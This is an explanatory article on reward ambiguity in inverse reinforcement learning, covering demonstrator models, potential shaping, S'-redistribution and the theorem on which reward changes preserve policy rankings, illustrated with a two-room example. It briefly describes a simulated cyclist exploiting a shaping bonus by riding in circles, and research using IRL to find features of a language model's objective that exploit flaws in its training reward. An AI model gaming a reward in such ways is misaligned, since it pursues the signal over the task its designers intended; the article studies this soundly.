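# Reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning and STARC distances between reward functions

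## What is inverse reinforcement learning trying to recover?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores every step the agent takes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL, an observer has the behaviour and tries to recover the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also described its central difficulty, which they called degeneracy, where many reward functions make the same observed behaviour optimal.

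Economists have worked on nearly the same problem for longer, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists typical cases from both fields: workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments, and expert pilots flying helicopters. In each case, the record contains the situations, the choices and what happened next, but not the rewards.

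### States, actions and the value of a policy

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. At each step the agent is in a state in $\mathcal{S}$ and picks an action in $\mathcal{A}$, and the transition function $\tau$ gives the probability of each possible next state. The distribution over starting states is $\mu_0$. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

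A very small MDP can illustrate most of the important points. An agent starts in room A of a two-room building and has two actions. *Stay* keeps it in its current room, and *move* takes it to the other room with probability 0.8 and otherwise has no effect. The discount factor is 0.9. The true reward is 1 for choosing *stay* in room B and 0 for everything else.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. An agent following $\pi$ produces a trajectory of states and actions. The trajectory's return $G$ is the discounted sum of its rewards, $R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$ The policy value $J(\pi)$ is the expected return when the agent's first state comes from $\mu_0$. Ranking all policies by $J$ gives the policy ordering, which is the same for two reward functions when they agree on every comparison between policies.

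In the two rooms, an agent that always stays never leaves A, so its policy value is 0. An agent that always moves also earns 0, because it never chooses stay in B. The sensible policy is to move in A and stay in B. Once in B, the agent earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Let $v$ be the policy's value from A. Trying the door gives no immediate reward, and one step later the agent is in B with probability 0.8 and still in A with probability 0.2, so $v = 0.9\,(0.8 \times 10 + 0.2\,v)$, which gives $v = 7.2/0.82 \approx 8.78$.

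That little equation is a Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(s)}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

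The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is how much better or worse the agent does by taking $a$ now instead of doing what it normally does. $V^\star$, $Q^\star$ and $A^\star$ are the versions for the best possible behaviour. The optimal advantage $A^\star$ is never positive, and it is zero exactly for the optimal actions. $V^\star$ is 8.78 in room A and 10 in room B. The optimal advantage is −0.88 for staying in room A for one step and −1.88 for trying to leave room B.

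An optimal policy takes only optimal actions in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is a slightly stronger condition than maximising $J$. Suppose the reward were instead 1 for staying in A. An agent that stays in A forever earns the maximum of 10 regardless of what it would do in B, because it never gets there. But its policy is optimal only if it would also return to A from B.

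The occupancy measure of a policy lists how often the policy makes each transition, with later occurrences discounted. For the sensible policy, the entries are 0.24 for a failed attempt to leave A, 0.98 for a successful one, and 8.78 for staying in B. $J$ is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for its transition, so it is linear in the reward, however complicated the environment.

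### Three models of the demonstrator

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. This assumption is called the demonstrator model, where the demonstrator is the agent being observed. IRL inverts the model by starting from the demonstrator's policy and looking for the reward that produced it. Most algorithms use one of three models.

The oldest model assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. It is simple but brittle, because if the record shows the demonstrator staying in A even once, the assumption implies that staying and moving are equally good there.

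The Boltzmann-rational model, which the field usually traces to Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta A^\star(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta A^\star(s,a')\big)}.$$

This policy is the softmax function applied to the optimal advantage $A^\star$. The parameter $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the demonstrator favors actions with higher advantage, from nearly random choice when $\beta$ is near zero to nearly optimal choice when $\beta$ is large. Replacing $A^\star$ with $Q^\star$ gives the same policy, because in each state the two differ by the same amount for every action.

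In the maximum causal entropy (MCE) model the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The objective is $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\big]$, where $H$ is the Shannon entropy of the action probabilities, largest when all actions are equally likely, and $\alpha = 1/\beta$. The solution is again a softmax, $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta Q^{S}(s,a)\big)$, but of the soft Q-function, the unique solution of

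$$Q^{S}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta Q^{S}(s',a')\big)\Big].$$

The word "causal" matters when the environment is random. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a bonus on the entropy of the whole trajectory would also reward the agent for randomness in the environment, and so push it towards risky actions. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. They also argue that the model is practical for learning from humans, who often make mistakes, because it gives every set of demonstrations a positive probability.

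With $\beta = 1$ and the true reward, the three models predict this in the two rooms:

| Demonstrator | Chance of move in A | Chance of stay in B | Policy value $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 1 | 8.78 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.706 | 0.867 | 6.27 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.661 | 0.841 | 5.80 |

The two noisy demonstrators behave differently because they make different assumptions about their own future actions. The Boltzmann demonstrator acts noisily now but evaluates its options as if it would act optimally from the next step on, which makes being in B worth 1.22 more than being in A. The MCE demonstrator accounts for its later randomness and places value on it, which reduces the difference to 0.93, so it tries the door a little less often.

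Economists derive the MCE formula from a different model, in which the agent always picks its best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with suitable scaling, this model and MCE yield the same policy from the same reward, so an observer cannot distinguish them by behaviour alone. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the economists' interpretation because they see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of their own choices.

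### Why not simply copy the policy?

Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to reproduce what the demonstrator did. It fits a policy directly to the demonstrations by supervised learning, and it needs no reward and no access to the environment. The extra work of IRL is justified only if it offers some benefit beyond reproducing the demonstrator's behaviour.

Researchers usually want the reward, rather than just the policy, because it can be reused when the environment changes. If someone rewires room A so that *stay* leads to B and *move* does nothing, a copy of the old policy keeps choosing *move* in A and earns 0 forever. An agent that knows the true reward replans, chooses *stay*, and earns 9. Economists want to know people's preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust describe the Danish tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world. It has varied so little that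 economists could not predict the effect of a cut from past tax changes. A team of economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how they would behave under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

A reward can also be a compact account of behaviour. Ng and Russell called it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes this line when explaining how a self-driving car could learn from human drivers. The two-room reward can be stated in a single sentence. Succinctness is relative, though. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of IRL, Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips, and those preferences take 360 million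 parameters to represent.

In other cases, researchers want the reward itself because they want to know what an agent is trying to achieve. Biologists have used IRL this way to study animals. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models, whose training leaves them with objectives that nobody wrote down explicitly. *IR$^3$* (2026) uses IRL to reconstruct the implicit objective of a model trained on human feedback and to search that objective for features that exploit flaws in the training reward. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a probability distribution over objectives instead of a single one, because a single estimate hides how many other objectives also fit.

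How accurately IRL must recover the demonstrator's reward depends on what the result is for. Skalse and Abate observe that when IRL is used for imitation, the inferred reward need not match the demonstrator's real intentions, as long as the imitation works. Matching those intentions is the main goal when IRL is used to understand the demonstrator.

### What unlimited data leaves open

A second reward function for the two rooms gives 1 for moving in A, 1 for staying in B, and 0 otherwise. We can call it the habit reward, since it rewards the agent for doing what the demonstrator does. Its only optimal policy is again to move in A and stay in B. An optimal demonstrator therefore behaves identically under the true reward and the habit reward, and no amount of observing the demonstrator in the original rooms can distinguish the two. In the rewired building, the two rewards lead to different behaviour.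 Pressing *move* in A forever earns 10 under the habit reward, while going to B earns only 9, so an agent that optimises the habit reward keeps pressing *move* in A and earns nothing under the true reward.

This is ambiguity, or partial identifiability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) formalise it in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat the data source as a function $f$ that maps a reward function to everything unlimited data would show. For demonstrations, that is the demonstrator's exact policy. If the true reward is $R^\star$, a sound learner ends up with some $R'$ such that $f(R') = f(R^\star)$, and cannot distinguish the two with more data. Let $g$ be whatever the user wants to compute from the reward. The ambiguity is harmless when $f(R') = f(R^\star)$ guarantees $g(R') = g(R^\star)$. With an optimal demonstrator,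 mistaking the habit reward for the true one does no harm if $g$ is the best policy in the original rooms, but gives the wrong policy if $g$ is the best policy in the rewired ones. A different demonstrator model changes $f$ and therefore the ambiguity. A Boltzmann demonstrator with the habit reward and $\beta = 1$ would choose the better action with probability 0.731 in both rooms, which an observer could eventually distinguish from 0.706 and 0.867.

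"Eventually" is a matter of sample size, and that is a separate kind of error. After 100 visits to A, an estimate of the 0.706 has a standard error of about 0.046; after 10,000 visits it is about 0.005. Much of the statistical theory of IRL concerns how fast such errors shrink. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who may query the expert and the environment in any state, and who wants the whole feasible set, meaning every reward that makes the expert optimal. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and tasks of $H$ steps, they prove that recovering the set to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, takes on the order of

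$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\Big)$$

samples at least, and that plain uniform sampling nearly achieves this. What improves with data is the estimate of the set. The set stays as large as it was.

The same division appears in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For entropy-regularised IRL with rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrated trajectories. But they measure that error on a scale set by the curvature of the loss, so errors count as zero in directions where the loss is flat because different weights fit the data equally well.

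Non-identifiability is easy to confuse with sampling error. Bou and colleagues measure non-identifiability by the spread of their distribution over objectives, and they treat the narrowing of that spread over successive rounds of data as progress in reducing non-identifiability. Some of the narrowing is just a reduction in ordinary sampling error. If the texts being compared never differ in some feature, exact Bayesian inference with the paper's prior leaves the weight on that feature as uncertain after the last round as it was before the first.

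Theorists of reward ambiguity usually assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. Real observers have only a sample of the demonstrator's behaviour, which gives them less information than the policy itself, so they face at least as much ambiguity as an observer who knows the policy.

### Which rewards fit, and is the learned one good enough?

Even when the policy is known exactly, researchers still need to describe the rewards that fit it and determine how badly an agent might act if it optimized the wrong one. Many rules have been proposed for picking a single reward, but they don't measure how much harm choosing one of the others might do.

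The other is to judge the reward that a learner has picked, assuming for the test that the true one is known. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, examine the obvious checks and find each inadequate. Comparing the two functions number by number fails because the size of the difference doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying the two-room reward by 100 changes the reward for staying in B by 99 but leaves the ranking of every policy unchanged. If the reward for staying in B is instead 0.01 in one function and −0.01 in another, the two are almost equal numerically, but the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

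Checking the learned reward on held-out data is no safer, because optimising a reward takes the agent to places the data did not cover. An optimal demonstrator soon reaches B and stays there. The habit reward and the true reward agree completely in B but differ in A, where the rewired building would keep the agent. One could also train a policy on the learned reward and score it by the true one, but that takes a lot of computation, and a poor score may result from the training rather than the reward.

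## Which changes to a reward leave the ranking of policies unchanged?

A useful comparison of two rewards has to disregard differences that never affect which of two policies is better. Scale is the simplest example, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number too. Potential shaping and S'-redistribution also leave the ranking unchanged. Potential shaping adds reward when the agent enters certain states and subtracts it later, while S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. In a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies alike only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

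### Potential shaping

Potential shaping uses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. It adds the discounted potential of the new state to each reward and subtracts the potential of the old one:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the two rooms, let $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 5$. Moving from A to B now adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward, each further step in B subtracts 0.5, and going back to A subtracts 5. The agent can't gain by repeatedly walking in and out of B, because the later subtractions exactly cancel the 4.5. If it leaves B straight away, it loses 5 one step later, which is worth 4.5 after discounting. If it stays in B forever, it loses 0.5 at every step, and those discounted losses also add up to 4.5.

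The cancellation works for any potential and any path. Over the first $T$ steps of a trajectory, the added terms are

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes: each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first and the last. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, so the return of every trajectory changes by exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$. Taking the average over start states gives

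$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\mu_0}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

The last term does not depend on the policy, so every policy's value shifts by the same constant. In the two rooms, the agent starts in A, where the potential is 0, so the sensible policy still earns 8.78. If the agent started in B, every policy would earn 5 less than before.

A second proof, in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation for the original reward and obtains the equation for the shaped one. Therefore $Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ and $V'^{\pi}(s) = V^\pi(s) - \Phi(s)$ for every policy, so the advantages don't change. Being in B is now worth 5 instead of 10 to an optimal agent, but trying to leave B still lowers its expected return by 1.88.

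Adding the same constant $c$ to every reward is a special case of shaping, with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. For example, when $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 1 to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of −10 in every state.

If an episode stops after $T$ steps, the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains and acts as a bonus for ending in some states rather than others. Skalse and colleagues therefore also require the potential to be zero in terminal states.

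### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

Designers often add bonuses to a reward because the original gives a learning agent too little guidance, but the bonuses can lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In a simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then give 2 − 1 = 1, and without discounting the agent can repeat this until its total exceeds the reward for reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the agent still gains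 3 for each step forward but loses 3 for each step back, so the loop gives −2, as it did without the bonus.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the set of optimal policies in every environment. They also proved that no other additive change is guaranteed to do so if nothing is known about the environment's dynamics.

To see why the converse holds, suppose that adding some function $F(s,a,s')$ never changes the optimal policies, whatever the original reward and environment. If the original reward is zero everywhere, all policies tie, so $F$ must preserve that tie in every environment.

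In one such environment, two actions both lead from $s$ to $s'$. If $F$ paid more for one action than for the other, it would break the tie, so $F$ cannot depend on the action. For the second step, pick any state $z$ and build an environment where an agent that reaches $z$ stays there. Let $W(s)$ be the discounted total of $F$ that the agent collects by going directly from $s$ to $z$ and remaining there. Now give the agent in $s$ a choice between going directly to $z$ and making a detour through $s'$. The direct route collects $W(s)$ and the detour collects $F(s,s') + \gamma W(s')$. These must also tie, so

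$$F(s,s') = W(s) - \gamma W(s'),$$

which is potential shaping with $\Phi = -W$.

The habit reward from the two-room example fails the first of these tests. It equals the true reward plus a bonus of 1 for choosing *move* in A. In the original building, that bonus doesn't change the best policy. But if someone locks the door, *move* and *stay* both leave the agent in A. The two actions are then equally good under the true reward, but *move* is strictly better under the habit reward.

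Complete ignorance of the environment is a strong assumption. A designer may know that an agent on a grid can only step to neighbouring squares without knowing where the walls are. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, prove that even with such partial knowledge, potential shaping is often the only safe addition. Their condition is that whenever two different states can follow $s$, the agent has different actions that can lead to them. The two rooms meet this condition, so even someone who knows that *stay* never changes the room, and is unsure only how often the door opens, can safely add only potential shaping.

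In their proof, Jenner and colleagues treat shaping as a gradient. In physics, a conservative force field is the gradient of a potential, so the energy needed to move through it depends only on where the path starts and ends. Jenner and colleagues define a discounted gradient, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, and treat an agent's return as the integral of the reward along its path. They call a reward conservative if all infinite paths from the same start have the same return, and prove that the conservative rewards are exactly the discounted gradients of bounded potentials.

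The analogy also gives a quick test, corresponding to the curl of a vector field, for whether a bonus is potential shaping. Potential shaping must add the same discounted total to any two two-step paths that share a start and an end. In the two rooms, the agent can stay in A and then move to B, or move to B and then stay there. Shaping with $\Phi(B) = 5$ adds 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 to the first path and 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.05 to the second. The bonus in the habit reward adds 0.9 to the first path and 1 to the second, so no potential can produce it.

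The 1999 theorem covers additions that are safe for every original reward. Two particular rewards can rank policies the same way in every environment even when shaping and scaling can't turn one into the other. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that is easy to adapt to the two rooms. One reward gives 1 if the agent chooses *stay* in B and remains there, and 0.5 if it chooses *stay* in B but moves to A. The other swaps these two numbers. Whatever the dynamics, each reward gives a positive average amount for choosing *stay* in B and nothing for anything else, so the two rank policies the same way.

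### Moving reward between outcomes

An agent chooses its action but has no control over which of the possible next states follows. Its policy value therefore depends on the reward for an action only through the average over those next states. S'-redistribution is any change from $R_1$ to $R_2$ that keeps this average the same for every state and action:

$$\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(R_2(s,a,s')-R_1(s,a,s')\big)=0.$$

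In the two rooms, suppose a successful attempt to leave A earns 5 and a failed attempt earns −20. The average reward for trying the door is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0, the same as under the true reward, so the value of every policy is unchanged.

Here is the true reward beside the shaped and the redistributed versions, for every transition that can happen:

| Transition | True | Shaped | Redistributed |
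|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A, reach B | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Move from A, door fails | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Move from B, reach A | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Move from B, door fails | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The sensible policy earns 8.78 under all three rewards, and any other policy that earns 8.78 under one of them also earns it under the other two. Someone who saw only the last column, though, might think its designer cared a lot about doors.

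Shaping changes the return of every trajectory from a given start by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of those trajectories as well as the ranking of policies. Redistribution preserves only average returns, so it can change how individual trajectories rank. For example, an agent that fails to open the door once, succeeds at the second attempt and then stays in B gets a return of 8.1 under the true reward, which is better than the 0 it would get by staying in A. Under the redistributed reward, its return is −20 + 4.5 + 8.1 = −7.4, which is worse than staying in A.

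Redistribution also depends on the exact transition probabilities. If the door opened only half the time, the same two numbers would lower the agent's reward by an average of 7.5 per attempt. An impossible transition contributes nothing to any average, so redistribution can set its reward to any value. For example, *Stay* never takes the agent from A to B, so a reward of a million for that transition changes nothing in this building.

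Shaping and redistribution are often combined. Many designers write rewards that depend only on the state and the action, and shaping usually makes such a reward depend on the next state too. Redistribution can then remove that dependence by replacing the rewards for the different outcomes with their average. For the shaped reward above, the averages are 3.6 for trying the door in A, 0 for staying there, 0.5 for staying in B and −4.1 for trying to leave. These rewards rank all policies in the same order as the original rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0.

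### The policy-ordering theorem

For given transition probabilities and a given discount factor, two rewards rank policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. Skalse and Abate proved this assuming finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state. Skalse and colleagues had earlier worked out which rewards share the same optimal policies, but left the full ranking for later work. The start distribution affects the ranking, but Skalse and Abate note in their 2024 paper that it does not affect whether two rewards agree on the ranking.

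The derivations above already show that these changes are harmless. The harder part is to show that nothing else is. The proof uses the occupancy measure, with one entry for each state and action instead of one for each transition:

$$d_\pi[s,a] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

For the sensible policy in the two rooms, the entries for successful and failed attempts to leave A combine into a single 1.22. Let $\vec{R}[s,a]$ be the average reward for taking $a$ in $s$. Two rewards have the same vector $\vec{R}$ exactly when they differ by S'-redistribution, and the policy value is

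$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi[s,a]\,\vec{R}[s,a].$$

Policies therefore affect $J$ only through these visit counts.

The counts cannot take arbitrary values, because an agent that visits a state must either have started there or have arrived from somewhere:

$$\sum_a d_\pi[s,a] = \mu_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} d_\pi[s',a']\,\tau(s\mid s',a').$$

There are $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ counts and one such equation for each state, which leaves $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ dimensions in which the counts can vary. Skalse and Abate show that the counts of policies do vary in all of these dimensions. They consider policies that give every action positive probability. Dividing the count for an action by the total for its state recovers the policy, so different policies of this kind have different counts. Invariance of domain, a theorem from topology, then implies that the counts of these policies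 fill a region of the full $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ dimensions.

Now suppose two rewards rank all policies the same way. Each $J$ is linear on that solid region, so policies with equal value form parallel flat slices. The two rewards must have the same slices, and their values must increase in the same direction. This is only possible if $J_1 = aJ_2 + b$ for some positive $a$ and constant $b$. Scaling $R_2$ by $a$ and then shaping it with a potential of $-b$ on the start states makes its policy values equal to those of $R_1$.

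For any $J$, the reward vectors that produce it form a space of $|\mathcal{S}|-1$ dimensions. Shaping with potentials whose average over the start distribution is zero leaves $J$ unchanged, and it also produces a space of $|\mathcal{S}|-1$ dimensions. This second space lies inside the first and has the same dimension, so the two are equal. Any two rewards with identical policy values therefore differ only by shaping and redistribution.

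A reward function consists of $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{S}|$ numbers, but most of them don't matter to the ranking. Redistribution makes all but $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ of them irrelevant, and shaping removes another $|\mathcal{S}|$, which leaves $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$. The count goes from 8 to 4 to 2 for the two rooms, and from 40,000 to 400 to 300 for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions. Scaling then removes the overall size of what is left, so only its direction matters.

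### Same best policy, different ranking

Someone who only wants an optimal policy can tolerate much larger changes. An optimality-preserving transformation replaces $R_1$ with any $R_2$ for which some function $\psi$ of the state satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\psi(s')\big] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is an optimal action in $s$ under $R_1$. Here $\psi$ is the optimal value function of the new reward. It can be anything, and so can the penalties for suboptimal actions, as long as they are penalties. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same set of optimal policies exactly when they differ by a transformation of this kind.

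For example, the habit reward has an optimal value of 10 in both rooms, because an optimal agent earns 1 at every step. With $\psi = 10$, the left-hand side is 10 for moving in A and for staying in B, and 9 for the other two choices.

The habit reward ranks the remaining policies quite differently from the true reward. For example, suppose a restless agent always moves, while a hesitant agent tries the door in A only one time in ten but stays in B once it gets there. Under the true reward, the hesitant agent earns 4.19 and the restless agent earns 0. Under the habit reward, the hesitant agent earns 4.77 and the restless agent earns 5.32, because the restless agent collects the bonus for moving each time it is back in A.

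If we shape a reward with its own optimal value function, the average reward for each action becomes that action's optimal advantage. In the two-room case, the true reward gives advantages of 0 for the two optimal actions, −0.88 for staying in A and −1.88 for trying to leave B. The last two values correspond to the two dimensions that remain in the count above. For the habit reward, both are −1. Any pair of negative numbers gives the same optimal policy, but only pairs in the ratio 0.88 to 1.88 give the same ranking of policies as the true reward.

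The actions that are optimal in each state determine the set of optimal policies, so there are only $(2^{|\mathcal{A}|}-1)^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ possible sets. The two-room example has nine possible sets but infinitely many policy orderings.

Skalse and colleagues argue for preserving the full ranking partly because agents in practice rarely find an exactly optimal policy. An agent that can only choose between the hesitant and restless policies will pick the better one under any reward with the true ordering, but the worse one under the habit reward.

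### Equivalent rewards can be easier or harder to learn from

An agent may find a good policy much faster with one reward than with another that orders policies the same way, and the purpose of shaping is to speed up this search. Klassen points out that the optimal value function is an ideal potential, since it makes the optimal value of every state zero. In the two rooms, staying in A would then give an immediate reward of −0.88, and an agent could behave optimally by looking one step ahead. Under the true reward, an agent that starts in A gets only zeros until it has found B and stayed there.

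The optimal value function isn't known before the task is solved, so designers use estimates. For a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and moves succeed 80% of the time, the 1999 experiments used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a badly chosen potential can slow learning and make the agent waste its exploration, although the optimal policy stays the same. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise separates the guarantee about policies from the speed of learning, which varies with the potential.

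For some algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but adds the potential to its initial Q-values. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and their behaviour is indistinguishable under a broad class of methods for choosing actions.

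The classical guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed, but many current methods revise the added signal as the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods with changing rewards and describes the relation between the speed of revision and the stability of learning as unresolved. Jenner and colleagues rederive an earlier result that the guarantee still holds when the potential depends on the time step. The sum still telescopes if the amount subtracted on leaving a state equals the amount added on entering it.

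Redistribution can also make learning harder by adding noise. Under the true reward, trying the door in A always gives 0, so the first attempt gives the exact average. Under the redistributed reward, it gives 5 or −20, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. An agent that estimates this average from experience needs about 10,000 attempts to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

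## How much of the reward do demonstrations reveal?

A demonstrator who never makes a mistake shows which actions are best in each state, but not by how much. A demonstrator who makes mistakes, but makes them less often when they would lose more reward, reveals much more. If the observer knows exactly how the mistakes depend on the reward, unlimited demonstrations determine the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which is enough to rank every policy in the same environment.

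### Ng and Russell's inequalities

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives a condition that picks out every reward for which a given policy is optimal, assuming the reward depends only on the current state. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this condition from the Bellman equation in a few steps.

A policy is optimal if its action has the highest Q-value in every state. When the reward depends only on the state, all actions there earn the same immediate reward, so they differ only in the expected value of the next state. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and relabel the actions so that the policy takes $a_1$ in every state. The policy is then optimal exactly when

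$$P_{a_1}V^\pi \succeq P_a V^\pi \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where $\succeq$ means that the inequality holds in every state. The value function is linear in the reward, $V^\pi = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities:

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0.$$

A constant reward, such as zero in every state, satisfies these inequalities for any policy, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Every state has the same value under such a reward, and it makes no difference where the agent goes next.

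The inequalities also constrain the reward only weakly in the two rooms. Suppose the reward depends only on the room. In both rooms, the demonstrator picks the action more likely to lead to B, so the inequalities require B to have at least as high a value as A. This holds whenever the reward in B is at least as high as the reward in A.

The constant reward still fits the demonstrations because the inequalities allow ties. An observer can exclude it by assuming that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability. Under a constant reward, such a demonstrator would sometimes stay in A, and the observer never sees that. Skalse and colleagues call such a policy maximally supportive and prove that it determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. These transformations can change the penalties for suboptimal actions but can't make those actions optimal.

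### A map of the rewards for two rooms

Up to shaping and redistribution, two numbers describe any reward for the two rooms. We can use shaping to make the reward for staying 0 in both rooms, and then call the reward for moving $x$ in room A and $y$ in room B. An agent in A gains $x$ by moving once and then staying wherever it ends up, compared with staying in A forever, and $y$ is the equivalent gain for an agent in B.

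Under the true reward, staying in A forever earns 0. Moving once and then staying earns 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 on average, so $x = 7.2$. An agent in B earns 10 by staying forever, but only 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 on average if it first tries to leave, so $y = -8.2$. The habit reward adds 1 for moving in A, so its coordinates are (8.2, −8.2).

Now suppose an optimal demonstrator moves from A and stays in B. With staying worth 0, the value of B is 0, and the value of A satisfies $v = x + 0.18v$, so $v = x/0.82$. Moving is better than staying in A when $v$ is positive, which means $x > 0$. Moving once from B is worth $y + 0.72v$, or about $y + 0.88x$, so staying there is better when

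$$y < -0.88x.$$

Together, the two conditions describe a wedge of about 49 degrees with its point at the origin. Even unlimited demonstrations reveal only that the reward is somewhere inside this wedge. It contains the true reward and the habit reward, but also (1, −100), where leaving B is a disaster, and (100, −88), where the demonstrator is almost indifferent in B.

The size of the angle depends on the choice of coordinates. If we instead plot the optimal advantages of the two suboptimal actions, the same rewards fill a quarter of the plane, because these advantages can be any two negative numbers. So the angle doesn't measure how much harm choosing the wrong reward within the wedge could do.

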